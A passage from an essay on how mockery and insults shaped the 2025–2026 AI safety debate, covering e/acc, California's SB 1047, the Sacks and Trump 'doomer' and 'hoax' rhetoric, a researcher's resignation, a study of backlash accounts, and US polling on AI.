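Mockery helped start the exchange. Alexander had ignored or politely disputed Pinker's opinions for years, but he demanded a debate when he felt insulted. As a result, thousands of people could read detailed cases for and against by two able writers. But the insults also took space from the arguments and made it harder for either man to concede a point without seeming to lose. In her Rand's words, the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about.

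### The statement on Anthropic

Five days before his long letter appeared, Pinker signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The new statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the other signatories included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both safety researchers and accelerationists signed.

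Some of these people had spent years calling one another doomers or deniers, but they still signed the same statement. To sign it, they had to agree about one company's conduct, but not about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone who expects extinction can think Anthropic is bringing it closer, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can object to a company that frightens the public about a product it is hurrying to sell.

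It is easier for people to unite against a common target than to agree about the future, and a shared dislike of Anthropic may not last through the next dispute over what governments should do. But the 22 forecasters had also found it easier to agree once somebody changed the question. By 24 November, the day after Pinker published his 52-minute letter, the organizers had counted more than a thousand signatures.

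## Has ridicule moved public opinion or policy?

Pinker and Alexander were competing for readers, but investors and politicians had been using the same insults for several years in fights over laws, and the outcomes of those fights are on record. Pollsters have also asked about AI often enough to show roughly what the public believed before and after the loudest of these fights, in September 2026.

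### From parody to manifesto

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a joke. Its name is a parody of "effective altruism", and its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos". *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left Google and was starting a company to design AI chips. Verdon and his friends argued from thermodynamics that life tends to capture more and more energy, and that people should help by building technology as fast as they can. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people should help.

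Marc Andreessen gave the movement a larger audience. In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he wrote that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would, and compared people who worry about AI risk to California's many cults. That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemy's ideas and Beff Jezos among the movement's patron saints. It called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed down, "a form of murder".

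President Biden was preparing an executive order on AI when the manifesto appeared, and he signed it two weeks later. The order required companies that train the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then Andreessen had endorsed Trump and given money to help elect him, partly because he disliked Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency. As a donor, he had influence that didn't depend on whether people laughed at the line about the toaster.

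Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that leaders of the AI industry published between 2017 and 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the leaders' faith in technology generally grew, and they disagreed with one another more sharply. Pérez-Urbina declines to say whether such texts changed anyone's mind, because effects on an audience are very hard to establish. The same caution applies to the manifesto.

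### "Science-fiction risks" in California

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer if its model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

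Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, told the *Financial Times* that the bill would create "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Yann LeCun blamed the bill on "a handful of delusional think-tanks". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, made a similar objection without the contempt. She wrote that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and faked images.

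Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm. Some researchers who openly share their models feared they would be liable for whatever strangers did with them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. After Wiener weakened it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had asked at a conference which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, so he had evidently heard something like Lofgren's objection. But in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also complained that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which suggests he did not think the danger was science fiction.

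Newsom may just have been polite to the losing side. A year later, though, he signed a milder law, also by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out the liability for catastrophes that companies had fought hard against. This suggests that he had worried more about the cost to California's industry than about looking foolish.

### Sacks and the "doomer cult"

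David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. By November he was blaming the public's dislike of AI on "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) said came mainly from effective altruists. He has also described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he says includes former Biden officials. "Doomer cult" became a common phrase among accounts that shared his view.

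Critics on the left use the word "cult" too. In September 2026, Torres called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and warned that Anthropic's sale of shares would send the movement billions of dollars. Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, while Sacks opposes most new rules. The insult is useful to both because it attacks the people giving the warnings and is compatible with any policy.

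The main decision in Sacks's case was whether American states could regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who feared that the ban would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Her objection was not about AI catastrophe, so calling people doomers did not answer it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump then sought much of the same result without Congress by ordering his Justice Department in December to challenge state laws in court.

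The insults have also irritated some conservatives, who are hard to dismiss as woke. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* complains that accelerationists treat anyone who fails to revel in the latest model as "a useful idiot" for a "safetyist" regime. It praises Pope Leo for seeing the problem more clearly, and notes that even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank known for defending free markets, now has a council with serious reservations about AI.

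### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on Twitter on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote, in a sentence Duncan quotes, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently because he expected people to say it was.

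Five days later the thread had 169 million views (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts drew when he left OpenAI. A view is counted whenever a post appears on a screen, and many people will have scrolled past. But Coxon's colleagues then made the story bigger by agreeing with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei also agreed with Coxon on most points and proposed a way to pace AI development.

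Doubts about Coxon came from the right and the left within days. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall ran Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), whose headline added that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Two days later Tenbarge, who writes a feminist newsletter, pointed to reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. That is a good reason to be careful with his claims about Anthropic in particular, but it matters less for his main complaint, which was about two companies and drew on three years.

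Trump joined in on 14 September, writing on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster" (quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He said it was a hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Trump added the marching robots himself, since Coxon had written about self-improving software.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump put warnings about AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he phoned a conference run by the *All-In* podcast while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was on stage, and told thousands of investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over."

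He also argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, and asked why company heads would want regulations that could cripple their own businesses. His question is a good one for anyone who thinks the warnings are advertising.

On 16 September an account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised in front of the Pentagon. According to Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, it was captioned with a promise that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". This joke about effective altruists had begun on anonymous Twitter accounts four years earlier.

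### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns about AI companies' conduct. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, he tried to find out where the attacks were coming from. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack.

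One line was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", another was that AI safety is connected to the "woke left", and a third was an attack on METR. A fourth was that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. This is an ordinary policy argument, so Johnston's backlash includes sober criticism as well as ridicule. All nine lines had been around for a long time and spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

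Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political organizations that work for the industry. They include Andreessen's firm, the *All-In* podcast, and three groups that oppose regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype.

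The links seem real, and some of these organizations openly acknowledge them. But Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he can't say what share of all the criticism came from people with something to gain. A sudden rise in criticism is also to be expected after a thread with 170 million views, even without coordination. Johnston has a side in this dispute himself, and he looked mainly at Twitter, where most voters don't spend their time.

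Johnston had better evidence of coordination in an earlier case. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, who all opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. People who form an opinion separately don't usually express it in the same way. The September accounts, however, could have been reacting to the same news.

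The people Johnston accuses say the other side is doing the same thing. As Coxon's thread spread, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI poses to the big companies. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay on the site of Ng's company, compares campaigns against AI to the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power, and argues that exaggerated fears lead to rules that leave everyone worse off.

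Sacks is right that safety groups have plenty of money, as Johnston concedes and Coefficient Giving's grants confirm. But a large grant budget isn't evidence that somebody planned the alarm, which Sacks would need to show that it was a plot.

His own side has plenty of money too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Innovation Council Action, which has his blessing, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections, and that Anthropic had set up a political fund for both parties. Readers have reason to be wary of everyone here, but they can't judge from that whether AI is dangerous.

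### What the public thought

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after September 2026. The table shows three series in which they did, from Quinnipiac University and Navigator Research, a group that advises American progressives on messaging.

| What Americans said | 2025 | 2026, before September | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
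| They want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% | not given | 66% |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% | 11% | 16%, then 21% |

The first row comes from two Quinnipiac University polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first of which surveyed 1,397 adults in March and the second of which was held in September. The other two rows come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People had already turned against AI by the spring, and by September their opinion of it had barely changed, but they cared more about it. Even so, in October 61 percent named inflation and the cost of living as a priority, about three times as many as named AI.

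Poll answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. In late September, Quinnipiac found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but someone can be concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked about likelihood instead. Of the 3,008 registered voters in that poll, which ended on 3 June, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues.

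Campaigners' polls need even more care. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. The examples made the question leading, yet only 63 percent said yes.

The accelerationists' opinion has never been popular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, five months before Andreessen's manifesto, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly and 64 percent thought it was developing too fast. Navigator found that 12 percent wanted less regulation.

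The public has more in common with critics who ridicule extinction risk but want AI companies regulated, though it doesn't ridicule the risk much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Yet about eight in ten adults in Labow's survey wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Most people seem to hold both worries, as Hoes and Gilardi also found. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* responds to such attitudes by advising campaigners to start with something else.

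### Why people who oppose the same companies laugh

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Alex Wennerberg went to a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic with a new book, *Hyperscale*. Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and protesters who fight data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed at the question, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

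Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound powerful and their ordinary harms sound trivial. Someone who believes this will think that taking warnings about it seriously helps AI companies, and that laughing at them is a way of fighting back. Tenbarge similarly contrasts talk of extinction with faked nude pictures and pollution from data centres, which are hurting people now.

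Data-centre protesters also have problems they can measure. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. Of the opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The pollsters offered only those reasons, so nobody could choose extinction. But people fighting a higher electricity bill don't need to argue about superintelligence, and they might lose their neighbours' support by raising it at a planning meeting.

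Wennerberg is willing to assume that the researchers mean what they say, but thinks their manner puts people off. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact. In a long, carefully qualified tweet, another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed that. He finds it easier to believe the protesters of the group Stop AI, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, though they seem a little mad to him.

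This means frightened people sound insincere if they stay calm and unhinged if they panic. Surgeons and soldiers also discuss death calmly, and nobody concludes that they don't believe in it. Hubinger's employer is a better reason for suspicion than his tone, because it builds the technology he fears.

Other critics object more to the people in AI safety than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world that leaves drones unregulated and pays "oddball drone bloggers" vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood would rather have experienced aviation engineers "in sensible khaki pants" and a long, boring process. The satire is about who should run that process. Many people in AI safety would welcome such a process for AI, and readers who remember only the dogs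 will miss how much the two sides agree.

### Ridicule, money, party and events

Two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, 54 percent of Republicans, the people his mockery was most likely to sway, still told Labow's interviewers that AI was developing too fast. In October, 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator that they wanted more regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, with 42 percent unsure. In the same poll, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety over innovation as their top priority in AI.

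Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats after Trump's posts, but they had been less worried before them too. In March, 28 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. In late September, the parties differed by 22 points on whether AI was moving too fast. Comparing two different questions is rough, but there is no sign here that the posts pushed the parties apart. More Republicans might still have become worried if Trump had not posted. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing the posts to some voters and not to others.

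Events did more than ridicule to raise attention to AI. AI was already climbing Navigator's list before Coxon, a researcher, resigned, during a year that included the break-in at Hugging Face. After he resigned, his colleagues agreed with him and the heads of the largest companies called for a slower pace. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week of September than in the whole year before. The mockers were reacting to this rise in attention and didn't stop it. The president also helped keep the subject in the news by spending a day posting about a hoax.

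The effect of ridicule on government policy is harder to judge. The White House gave the mockers much of what they wanted, but Trump had favoured faster AI from the start. Basu lists several reasons for its appeal to him, including a race with China, a booming stock market, the building of data centres and power plants, and rich executives who compete for his attention. Any of these would have given him a reason to oppose regulation even without the ridicule. Ridicule gave his administration a way to dismiss the warnings without answering them, and it may have made some Republican politicians reluctant to repeat them, though I know of none who has admitted to that.

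One attack had a visible result fairly quickly. In November 2025, Leading the Future, which has $100 million to spend for the AI industry, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill on AI safety standards, was running for Congress in a crowded field and was far behind the leaders. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the attack gave his campaign "a nice boost", and Bores was almost flattered.
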